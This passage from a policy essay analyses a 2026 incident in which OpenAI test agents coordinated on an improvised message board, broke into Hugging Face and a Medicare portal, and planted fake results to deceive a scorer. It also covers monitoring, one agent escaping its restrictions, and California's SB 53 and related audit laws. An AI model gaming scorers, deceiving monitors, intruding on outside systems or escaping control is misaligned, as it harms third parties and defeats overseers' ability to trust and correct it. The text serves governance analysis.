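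The concentration reply conflates holding the records of a failure, understanding them, and noticing that the failure has harmed somebody. In mid-July, OpenAI held the records and Hugging Face had noticed the harm, but nobody understood the records well enough to connect them to the harm.

### Understanding the records

On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report and a summary. The same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, published a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of the experimental model,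 and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. Most of them being the same model may help to explain why so many went wrong together, as banks did when they all relied on the same risk weight.

The explanation of the attack changed between July and August. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had been trying to obtain the solutions to their test. Hugging Face's investigators reached the same conclusion after reconstructing about 17,600 of the intruder's actions. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes their finding that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat by stealing the answers.

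Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and it pointed to a different motive. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks with no legitimate solution. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers by cheating. But they had read a paper about the test and reasoned that an automatic scorer would reject answers reached in the wrong way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that the company's own scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

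The motive affects what would prevent a repetition. A company that believed the July explanation would secure its answer keys better, while one that believed the August explanation would also look for impossible tasks in its tests. The evidence for looking is strong. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. But the motive is still not fully settled, because OpenAI's technical report, from the same day as the independent account, still describes the agents as looking for solutions.

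Even this degree of understanding took a lot of work. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because they went back twice for more data, and they substantially revised their findings each time. They also used roughly $400,000 worth of computing.

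Three people could not have read all this in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise it. They caught it making errors and suspected that it described the agents too charitably. They did not catch it lying but could not rule that out. The records were not wholly reliable either, because agents had inserted fake results into about 7 per cent of the transcripts to test ways of deceiving the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only small and obvious cases, and OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors see. Still, atmospheric scientists do not have this difficulty, because CFCs cannot alter the instruments that measure them.

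An authority that had received copies of everything on 14 July would therefore have had an enormous archive without an explanation of what had happened. OpenAI is still reviewing its own records. On 28 July it said it had found a small number of other cases in which its models had used exposed credentials on outside services. By the time its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry late in the year, it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models help review about 50 petabytes of data. The July and later counts don't cover quite the same thing, but a regulator who asked for the number of incidents would have received a very different answer in July than late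 in the year.

### Who noticed the harm

One of the incidents OpenAI missed happened before the Hugging Face attack. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), its agents got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence from documents tabled in November. OpenAI learned of the breach about eight weeks after it happened and emailed the agency that runs the portal about four weeks later, on 10 September. The agency saw the email a day later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

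Other developers had similar incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's announcement on 30 July covered breaches of three organisations dating back to April. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May.

| Incident | When it happened | Who disclosed or confirmed it | When | Delay |
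|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, to the public | 16 July | 5 days from the start |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, to the Australian government | 10 September | 12 weeks |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Anthropic, to the public | 30 July | 3 to 4 months from the earliest |
| Google's incident | May | Google, to the public | September | 3 to 5 months |

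The delay was by far the shortest when the victim noticed the harm itself. That counts against the concentration reply, because an authority that listened only to developers would have learned of the most serious of these attacks from OpenAI on 21 July at the earliest, five days after Hugging Face described it on its website.

But victims do not always notice. Kwon told the inquiry that the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated", and he agreed that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Hugging Face is a technology company with software that watches for intruders, and the agents ran their own commands on 41 of its servers. A quieter intrusion into a less watchful organisation may go unnoticed. The table also cannot include incidents that neither the developer nor the victim has found, so it probably overstates how observant both are.

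Sometimes an outsider can stop the harm without knowing that an AI model is involved. In 122 test runs by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, an open-source maintainer rejected the malicious code. Maintainers look after freely shared software and decide which changes to accept. They can reject a suspicious change because they have local knowledge of their own project that no AI developer has.

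A rule that ignores local knowledge can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's staff began analysing the attack, they gave records of the intruder's commands to leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from somebody planning one. Hugging Face knew its purpose was defensive but had no quick way to prove it. It switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. It stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access to its models. The programme checks who users are before giving them this access, so it helps only defenders who applied before an attack or whom OpenAI agrees to admit quickly.

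### Scattered inside one company

OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble well before July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

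On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after heavy traffic from the agents took down a shared service. The people leading the response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Their staff blocked the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. Testing resumed on 7 July. The agents had a new board the next day and attacked Hugging Face three days later.

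*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* applies Hayek's argument to knowledge inside software companies and describes three ways a company can fail to act on what its people know. The knowledge may be scattered across different roles. Employees may not recognise the significance of what they know, like an engineer who knows that a system keeps deleted data for 72 hours but sees only a technical trade-off. Managers may also discount what employees say about subjects thought to be outside their expertise. The paper argues that a company has nothing like the price system to carry this knowledge to the people who need it.

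OpenAI's published account fits the first two descriptions well. One team saw the message board in May and a different team handled the July incident, and the staff on call in June tolerated an activity that later made the attack possible. There is no public evidence of the third, that somebody raised the alarm and managers dismissed it. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs, so this could change.

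Better communication might have corrected the mistake of 5 July, when the leaders lacked facts that colleagues had, but not the decision of 27 June, because the people who made it already knew about the message board and misjudged it. It is unclear from the published account how far the wish to finish the test influenced them. If it did, incentives also contributed to the June failure.

There are few frontier developers, but each employs many people, and a regulator's letter reaches only some of them. In early July, a regulator who wrote to the leaders of OpenAI's security response would have heard about a damaged service and a repair, because that was all the leaders understood. A member of the team that saw the agents in May could have told the regulator more. Duties to report incidents and independent evaluators who work inside a developer are partly attempts to obtain this knowledge.

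Even so, knowledge scattered within a company is a much smaller problem than the one Hayek described. Everyone at OpenAI works for the same management, which can order one team to tell another what it has seen. After the attack, OpenAI wrote rules on which kinds of agent behaviour staff must report and who can stop a test. A planner has no such power over an economy's shippers and factory managers, and would not know which of them to ask.

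### What only the developer could do

Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but could not switch them off. When the agents stopped attacking Hugging Face, they turned to OpenAI's network and continued until 19 July. OpenAI then began shutting down the test. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work involving the experimental model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model itself. Only OpenAI could have done this, and nobody outside it knew which company to ask until 20 July.

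Only OpenAI, the developer, had the evidence of how the behaviour began. When it searched its old training records, it found that agents had increasingly learned to probe the systems around them, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. In one case, an agent assigned to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high reward. Agents working on separate tasks had also begun to leave messages for one another during training. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training in which it deliberately taught models to work together.

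The independent investigators could not check this account. OpenAI had limited their work to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour arose in training. The Medicare breach happened eight days before that period began. The investigators also could not question the experimental model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation into the causes of such an incident could take weeks or months and would need deep access.

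The third premise of the concentration reply therefore holds up better than the second. Three outsiders with six days of access learned enough to revise OpenAI's explanation of its agents' motive. They obtained the records easily once OpenAI agreed to share them, and an authority with legal powers might not need that agreement. The second premise, that developers already hold the knowledge, is weaker because much of the knowledge in this case did not exist until people investigated, which they did because somebody had noticed harm.

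OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents were often frank in their reasoning. One wrote that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized". But OpenAI improved its detection tools after studying this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence that they would catch a different kind of attack. An alert might not have stopped the agents either, because the staff who answered an alarm on 27 June let the test continue.

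A later episode suggests that stopping agents remains harder than detecting them. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that on 20 September an agent in a training run escaped its restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested these allegations. If they are accurate, OpenAI reacted far faster than it had in May and June, but agents working at machine speed can do a lot in two hours.

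### Learning from a break-in

The events at OpenAI in May and June were small failures of the kind Wildavsky hoped people would learn from, since they involved the same sort of message board and the same unauthorised internet use as the July attack. OpenAI noticed several of them but did not learn enough to prevent the attack.

Other organisations have learned from the attack without anybody directing them to. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises network defenders to isolate any system that runs code, to watch the accounts that machines use, and not to assume that their investigative tools will work on material from a real attack. It describes these lessons as older than the incident. Defenders can apply them to their own networks, which they know better than any authority does. This is how Wildavsky expected a society to become resilient.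 The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta suggest that developers were also examining their own tests more closely.

The comparison with Wildavsky's trials has limits, however. The first users of a new machine usually know they are taking a risk, but Hugging Face had never heard of OpenAI's test and had to spend days containing it. OpenAI had some reason to avoid such an accident, but much of the damage fell on another company, which weakens the incentive to be careful.

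There may also not be many more trials of this size. One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a guess, but the fake results in the transcripts give some reason to take it seriously. People could reconstruct this attack because the agents left an almost complete account of it, including their reasoning. If a more capable model could hide its actions thoroughly, people would learn much less from the next attack and might not know it had happened.

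For now, outsiders lose more lessons because developers do not publish them. According to the California complaint, OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public by mid-November but had told investigators that there were more than 80. Many of these may have been minor, and not all were necessarily successful attacks. But if the complaint is right, more than 50 incidents have been unavailable for other developers and possible victims to study. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had delayed telling those affected by the Medicare breach because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said the company had learned that it is better to tell people even when it has only partial information. Hugging Face had done that on 16 July, when it publicly described the attack without knowing who was behind it.

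## California's frontier AI laws: defining the catastrophe and learning from developers

Hugging Face chose to publish what it knew about the July attack. A California law, SB 53, now requires AI developers to publish some of what they know. To write it, legislators had to decide which disasters they wanted to prevent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed their first attempt, a stricter bill called SB 1047, on 29 September 2024, and SB 53 became law exactly a year later. According to Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California, so the state can regulate much of the industry on its own.

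### Writing down the catastrophe

AGORA's text of the vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) named three kinds of "critical harm". The first was a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties. The second was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The third was harm on that same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity, so developers would have had to guard against disasters it did not name. It gave no number for "mass casualties".

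SB 53 has no such catch-all. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a frontier model giving expert-level help with a weapon of the kinds above, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

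An earlier draft of SB 53 set the number of victims at 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Science can't settle whether 50 or 100 is right, but the choice matters little for prevention, because the same safeguards stop a weapon from killing 60 people or 110. The requirement that the harm come from a single incident excludes far more than the number of victims does. If criminals used a model to cheat a million people out of $2,000 each in separate frauds, SB 53 would not treat the $2 billion loss as a catastrophe. The law therefore avoids the moderate, widespread harms in Dickinson's examples, where a legislature needs to know much more about what people want.

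The definition is less exact about probability. SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophe without giving a figure, so developers have to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is material, and a court may later disagree. An early version of SB 1047 set a much stricter standard. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. Developers still cannot confidently estimate how much a new model would help a novice in a laboratory, so few could honestly have ruled out such help for a very capable model. The later version required "reasonable care" instead.

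### What developers had to do

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Before training | Adopt a safety protocol, guard against theft and be able to shut the model down | No specific duty |
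| Before or at release | Test the model and withhold it if the risk is "unreasonable" | Publish a report, which for large developers must summarise their risk assessments |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

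SB 1047 would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations and guidance. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model.

SB 53 specifies the catastrophes to prevent and lets developers decide how to prevent them. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides when a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must follow its own framework or face a fine. This approach relies on engineers' local knowledge of their own systems, much as the ozone treaty relied on manufacturers to find substitutes for CFCs.

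Unlike the treaty, which limited how much of the chemicals each country could make, SB 53 does not limit how much risk a developer may take. A company could publish a framework that tolerates a great deal of risk and follow it without breaking the law. It also has a reason to write the framework vaguely, because a precise promise is easier to break. Publication creates some pressure against lax or vague frameworks, since customers, journalists and rival companies can compare them.

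SB 1047 came closer to a true limit because it would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But somebody would have had to judge what was unreasonable, and a mistake could have kept a useful model off the market. A mistake in SB 53 mostly means extra paperwork for a developer. Legislators further reduced the consequences of a mistake by cutting the bill's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before passing it, according to a California Legislature analysis. For comparison, OpenAI was spending $500,000 a day to review its agents' records in late 2026.

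### Newsom's objections

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that it might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. His main complaint was that SB 1047 covered models based on the cost and quantity of computation used to train them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security".

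He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. It applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. This is a good objection to a law about unfair hiring or medical errors, where the harm depends on what the system is used for, but it is much weaker for the disasters that SB 1047 listed. A person who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot, and its answer is no safer if the chatbot is usually used to summarise emails.

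The objection about size is stronger, yet SB 53 kept the same figure of 10^26 operations. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because a badly placed threshold does more damage in a law that can stop a model's release than in one that mainly requires a published document. But the figure still determines which developers have to publish anything, and it becomes less accurate every year.

### How a compute threshold ages

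An operation here is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. SB 1047 defined a large computing cluster as one that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because they never use a cluster's full capacity.

Legislators chose this measure because nobody can test a model before it exists, but a developer knows in advance roughly how much computation it will use. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the amount from the size of the developer's data centres. Computation is therefore a stand-in for danger, though a less stable one than the ozone treaty's tonnes of CFCs, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

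If the computation needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until a tenth of the original amount is enough is:

months = 12 × log 10 / log r

Suppose a dangerous ability required 10^26 operations when SB 53 became law in September 2025. The table shows how long it would take before 10^25 operations were enough, and how many would be needed at the end of November 2026, 14 months after enactment.

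| Yearly fall in computation needed | Months until 10^25 is enough | Needed after 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 15 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 16 times | 10 | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| 60 times | 7 | 8.4 × 10^23 |

The slowest rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year (95 per cent interval 1.8 to 5.3). The estimate is based on how well models released between 2012 and 2023 predicted text. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* puts yearly efficiency gains at around 400 per cent, a fivefold improvement, which is close to the second row. Aaron Scher proposed the fastest rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*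 (2025), and the rate of 16 is an intermediate case.

By the end of November, the slowest and fastest rates imply amounts of computation that differ more than thirtyfold. Even that range may not contain the right answer, because the rates measure improvement at predicting text or on general tests, not at designing a pathogen or breaking into a computer. A legislature would need the rate for those skills, which nobody has measured well.

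The threshold will also cover some models that are harmless by the standards of the day. As computation gets cheaper, more companies will train models with more than 10^26 operations, including, as Ball notes, small firms that may be unable to comply with the rules. SB 53's revenue test exempts these firms from its heaviest duties, but it doesn't extend the law to a dangerous model trained with only 10^25 operations.

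Revising the threshold would help. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have set a new one by regulation every year from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology recommends changes every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. This keeps legislators in control of a decision that affects an entire industry, but adds a delay. If the computation needed falls by a factor of 16 each year, a threshold that was exactly right one January would be 16 times too high a year later.

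Frequent revision creates a problem for the concentration reply. If the authority keeps lowering a threshold to cover the same danger, the threshold will eventually apply to companies, universities and hobbyists all over the world, and the authority will no longer be dealing with a few developers. Ball expects any expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year or so, and he values rules at the frontier because they give governments a "preview" of what many others will soon be able to do. According to SB 53's findings, smaller companies' models may also pose catastrophic risks in future, and the state may then need more legislation. On this view, knowing what frontier models can do gives a government time to prepare, for example by screening DNA orders, but does not let it contain the danger permanently.

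### Companies instead of models

Ball prefers rules about companies partly because it is increasingly unclear what counts as one model. He says developers adjust their models almost weekly and may one day train them continuously. He also says many thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to further training after the main run. SB 53 partly fixes this by also counting the computation used in later training. A rule about companies would cover everything a developer does, including its research practices and the models it keeps for its own use, such as the experimental one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

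SB 53 combines the two approaches. It applies only to companies that have trained a model above the threshold, and only those with revenue of more than $500 million must publish a framework. Revenue is an awkward measure of danger, because a start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a leading model before it sells anything. Such a company would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, such as its intended uses, but it would not have to publish how it assesses the risk of catastrophe. A test based on research spending would cover it. But neither a test of company size nor a computation threshold would catch a small company that copies a large one's methods cheaply.

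### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

A state could also let victims sue instead of relying on frameworks and thresholds, which is roughly what Dickinson recommends. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will compare that expense with the cost of precautions, which it knows better than any official does. The Hayekian advantage is that the state does not have to learn either figure in advance.

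In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out when liability works better than regulation. His first point was that liability has an advantage when companies understand a risk better than the regulator does, because the regulator would set standards too high for some companies and too low for others. Shavell thought companies usually do understand the risks better, since they learn about an activity by carrying it out. He made an exception for risks that only deliberate research or special expertise can reveal. A single company may not find such research worth paying for, but a government can pay for it once for everyone.

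He then considered whether the injurer could pay. Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets can remove a 1 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society would want the company to spend up to that amount. But the company can lose only the $20 billion it has, so the threat of a lawsuit would motivate it to spend at most $200 million. An injurer may also avoid being sued, because the victims are scattered, the harm appears years later or nobody can trace the cause. If the victims of this disaster had only an even chance of identifying the company, it would spend at most $100 million, a tenth of what society would want. Shavell's last consideration was the cost of running each system, which favours liability because courts are needed only when harm occurs.

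Developers' limited ability to pay for an AI catastrophe and their chance of escaping suit both favour regulation. An epidemic could easily cost more than any developer is worth, and Hugging Face could not have sued OpenAI in the week when it did not know whose agents had attacked it. Knowledge favours regulation less clearly, because developers know their own safeguards best. But the trial of novices in a laboratory is the kind of research Shavell's exception describes, because its results are useful to every developer and ordinary business would never have produced them.

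Shavell thought a society could use both regulation and liability. Regulators make mistakes and miss dangers, and liability gives companies a reason to take care where no rule applies. California has both, because SB 53 leaves developers' duties under other laws in place.

### What reaches the state

Regulation can improve on liability only if the regulator learns something. SB 53 gives it several ways to learn. Large developers must publish their frameworks and their reports on new models. Every few months, they must also send the state's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office.

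The events of July 2026 suggest that this last channel is narrow. Under SB 53, the loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face apparently hurt nobody, and a few days' disruption at one company is unlikely to have cost $1 billion. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did plant fake results to test ways of deceiving a scorer, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether this provision applies. It is strange that the duty to report one of the year's best-known failures should depend on such an argument.

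A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so it doesn't have to report one it hasn't noticed. The vetoed SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours from when they learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. It also defined incidents more broadly, to include a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI's staff knew in June that agents were using an unauthorised message board. Under SB 1047, they would have had to ask whether that was reportable, and asking might have led somebody to take the board more seriously.

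Few people will read a report once it arrives. The Office of Emergency Services may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law keeps it out of public records and doesn't provide for sending it to other developers. From January 2027, the public will get an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information". Hayek's complaint about statistics applies here, since another company would not learn from a total of six incidents that it should look for impossible tasks in its own tests. Some secrecy is sensible because a detailed account might help an attacker, but the biologists who found the flaw in DNA screening shared it privately with the companies that needed to fix it.

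Employees are another source of knowledge. SB 53 protects those who warn the state attorney general or a federal authority of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047 would have covered every employee, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. SB 53's narrower rule fits a company whose safety team knows everything important, but at OpenAI, knowledge of the message board was scattered across several teams. An engineer who fixes overloaded servers may not count as responsible for catastrophic risk, and would then have to rely on California's general protections for employees who report lawbreaking.

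Developers lack some of the relevant knowledge. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study that Microsoft helped fund, trace AI systems along a supply chain. The developer knows a model's limitations but not how people will use it. Another company, the deployer, adapts the model for a particular purpose, often with less technical skill than the developer. The user understands the task but may never hear of faults that the developer found. Some risks come from interactions between these companies' technologies, so nobody knows of them until the system is running.

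This is a problem for the concentration reply's second premise, but how serious it is depends on the catastrophe. Reed and colleagues are mainly concerned with businesses such as banks, which must answer for what their AI systems do to customers. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a virus is dealing almost directly with the developer, so the chain hardly matters. It matters more when a power company connects an agent to its own control software. The developer may not know what the agent can reach, and SB 53 puts no duties on the power company.

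### Reasons not to look

Requiring companies to disclose risks can also discourage them from investigating those risks. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled companies that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a company can investigate, publish good news and keep quiet about bad news. If disclosure is mandatory, it must publish bad news too, so companies investigate less. The same holds where a company is liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. It does not hold under strict liability, where a company must pay for any harm it causes regardless of what it knew, because staying ignorant would not reduce its liability.

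SB 53 creates some of this incentive because its reporting deadline runs from discovery, and because it excuses false statements about risk that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The more thoroughly a developer searches its old records, the more incidents it may find and have to report, and plaintiffs can use those incidents against it. The fines are too small to matter much to a large company, but lawsuits and bad publicity do matter.

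Companies still have reasons to investigate. They want products that work, and a scandal is usually worse when it comes out later. OpenAI reviewed its records at great expense in 2026, though only after an attack had become public. A legislature can also require companies to investigate. SB 1047 would have made developers test their models for critical harms and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Courts would have considered how rigorously a developer had investigated when judging whether it had taken reasonable care. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess risk but does not set a minimum amount of testing. A drawback of leaving the method to developers is that they also choose how much to find out.

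### Competing regulators

A third party might do better if companies will not look hard enough and officials do not know where to look. Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would be among the regulated companies. The government would set the outcome it wants, such as an acceptably low rate of accidents from self-driving cars. Private regulators would compete to find the best way to achieve it, and the government would audit them and withdraw the licences of those that fail.

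The design divides the work according to who knows what. Elected officials decide what the public wants, and competing specialists look for methods that officials could not have specified. Hadfield and Clark think industry has no right to make the officials' decision. The design is Hayekian in that competition discovers information nobody had at the outset. Because several regulators would try different methods, the design might also reduce the danger of one mistaken official estimate spreading through a whole industry, as the banks' risk weights did.

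Under Ball's version of private regulation, a developer could choose to submit to a private body's oversight and in return receive protection from lawsuits over what its customers do with its models. He cites Hayek's distinction between an order based on general processes and one aimed at a particular goal, and he prefers the former for AI. He fears that teachers, doctors, lawyers and others whose jobs AI threatens would lobby a central regulator to hold the technology back. That is a serious risk for an agency with power over AI in general, but these groups would have much less reason to lobby an agency whose powers covered only AI's help with weapons and loss of control over AI.

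Both designs need some way to tell a good private regulator from a bad one, which is harder with catastrophes than with car accidents because catastrophes are much rarer. Suppose two private regulators each supervise five companies for ten years. Under the better regulator, each company has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and under the worse one the chance is 1 per cent. The better regulator has a 95 per cent chance of finishing the decade without a catastrophe, and the worse one has a 61 per cent chance. Both will probably have perfect records, even though one allows ten times as much risk as the other. Companies would then have a strong incentive to choose whichever was cheaper or less demanding.

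Hadfield and Clark's examples, such as the frequency of fraudulent transactions, avoid this difficulty because the failures are common enough to count. For rare disasters, a government would have to judge private regulators by other measures, perhaps how many planted faults they find or how quickly they detect small incidents. It would then need to know which small failures come before large ones, so it would again face part of the knowledge problem.

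California adopted a cautious form of the idea on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. An early draft of SB 813 was close to Ball's proposal. It might have protected developers from liability over models that a private organisation had certified, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025). Fathom sponsored the bill, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal in 2025.

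The final law offers developers much less. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that the state will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to use them. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This is a modest reward, and an audit that finds faults may hurt a company that does not fix them, so the companies most willing to pay for audits may be those that expect to pass. Investors could partly correct this by treating the lack of an audit as a warning, as Mondaq advises.

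From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law to register with the state. To keep auditors independent, it bars them from reviewing their own earlier work, taking on a client in which they have a financial interest that could impair their objectivity, or assigning staff who, within the past year, were responsible at that client for the subject of the audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, said industry could not be left to "grade its own homework" when she spoke to CBS News for *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

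SB 53, though, mainly requires a large developer to follow the framework it wrote itself. The audits that both new laws define check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised but cannot object that it promised too few. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both new laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. A critic worried about official error might welcome having several regimes, but they raise compliance costs for companies that have to satisfy more than one.

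### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who visits once a year sees documents, but an evaluator who works inside a developer can also hear what engineers say to one another, notice which alarms they ignore and learn some of the skills that reports leave out. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for such embedded evaluators in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for other companies. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

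Embedded evaluators could overcome two of the obstacles that appeared in July. They could carry knowledge between teams that do not talk to each other, and they could report an incident without waiting for the developer to recognise it. They would still have to understand what they saw, which the staff who dismissed the message board in June did not. An outsider with no stake in finishing the test might have judged it differently. But that advantage could fade after years of working beside the same people, particularly if the developer chooses the evaluators, pays them and decides what they may publish.

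The companies can withdraw or reinterpret their voluntary pledges. Newsom took a step towards a legal duty on 18 September, when he ordered a state agency to consult national experts on placing designated verification organisations inside frontier developers. According to Mondaq, the agency also had to consider a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models, independent checks of developers' published frameworks, and wider incident reporting covering loss of control. Its advice was due on 16 November. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for designating verification organisations. Unless it acted sooner, any evaluators working inside the companies in December 2026 were there on terms the companies set.

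## A treaty against building superintelligence

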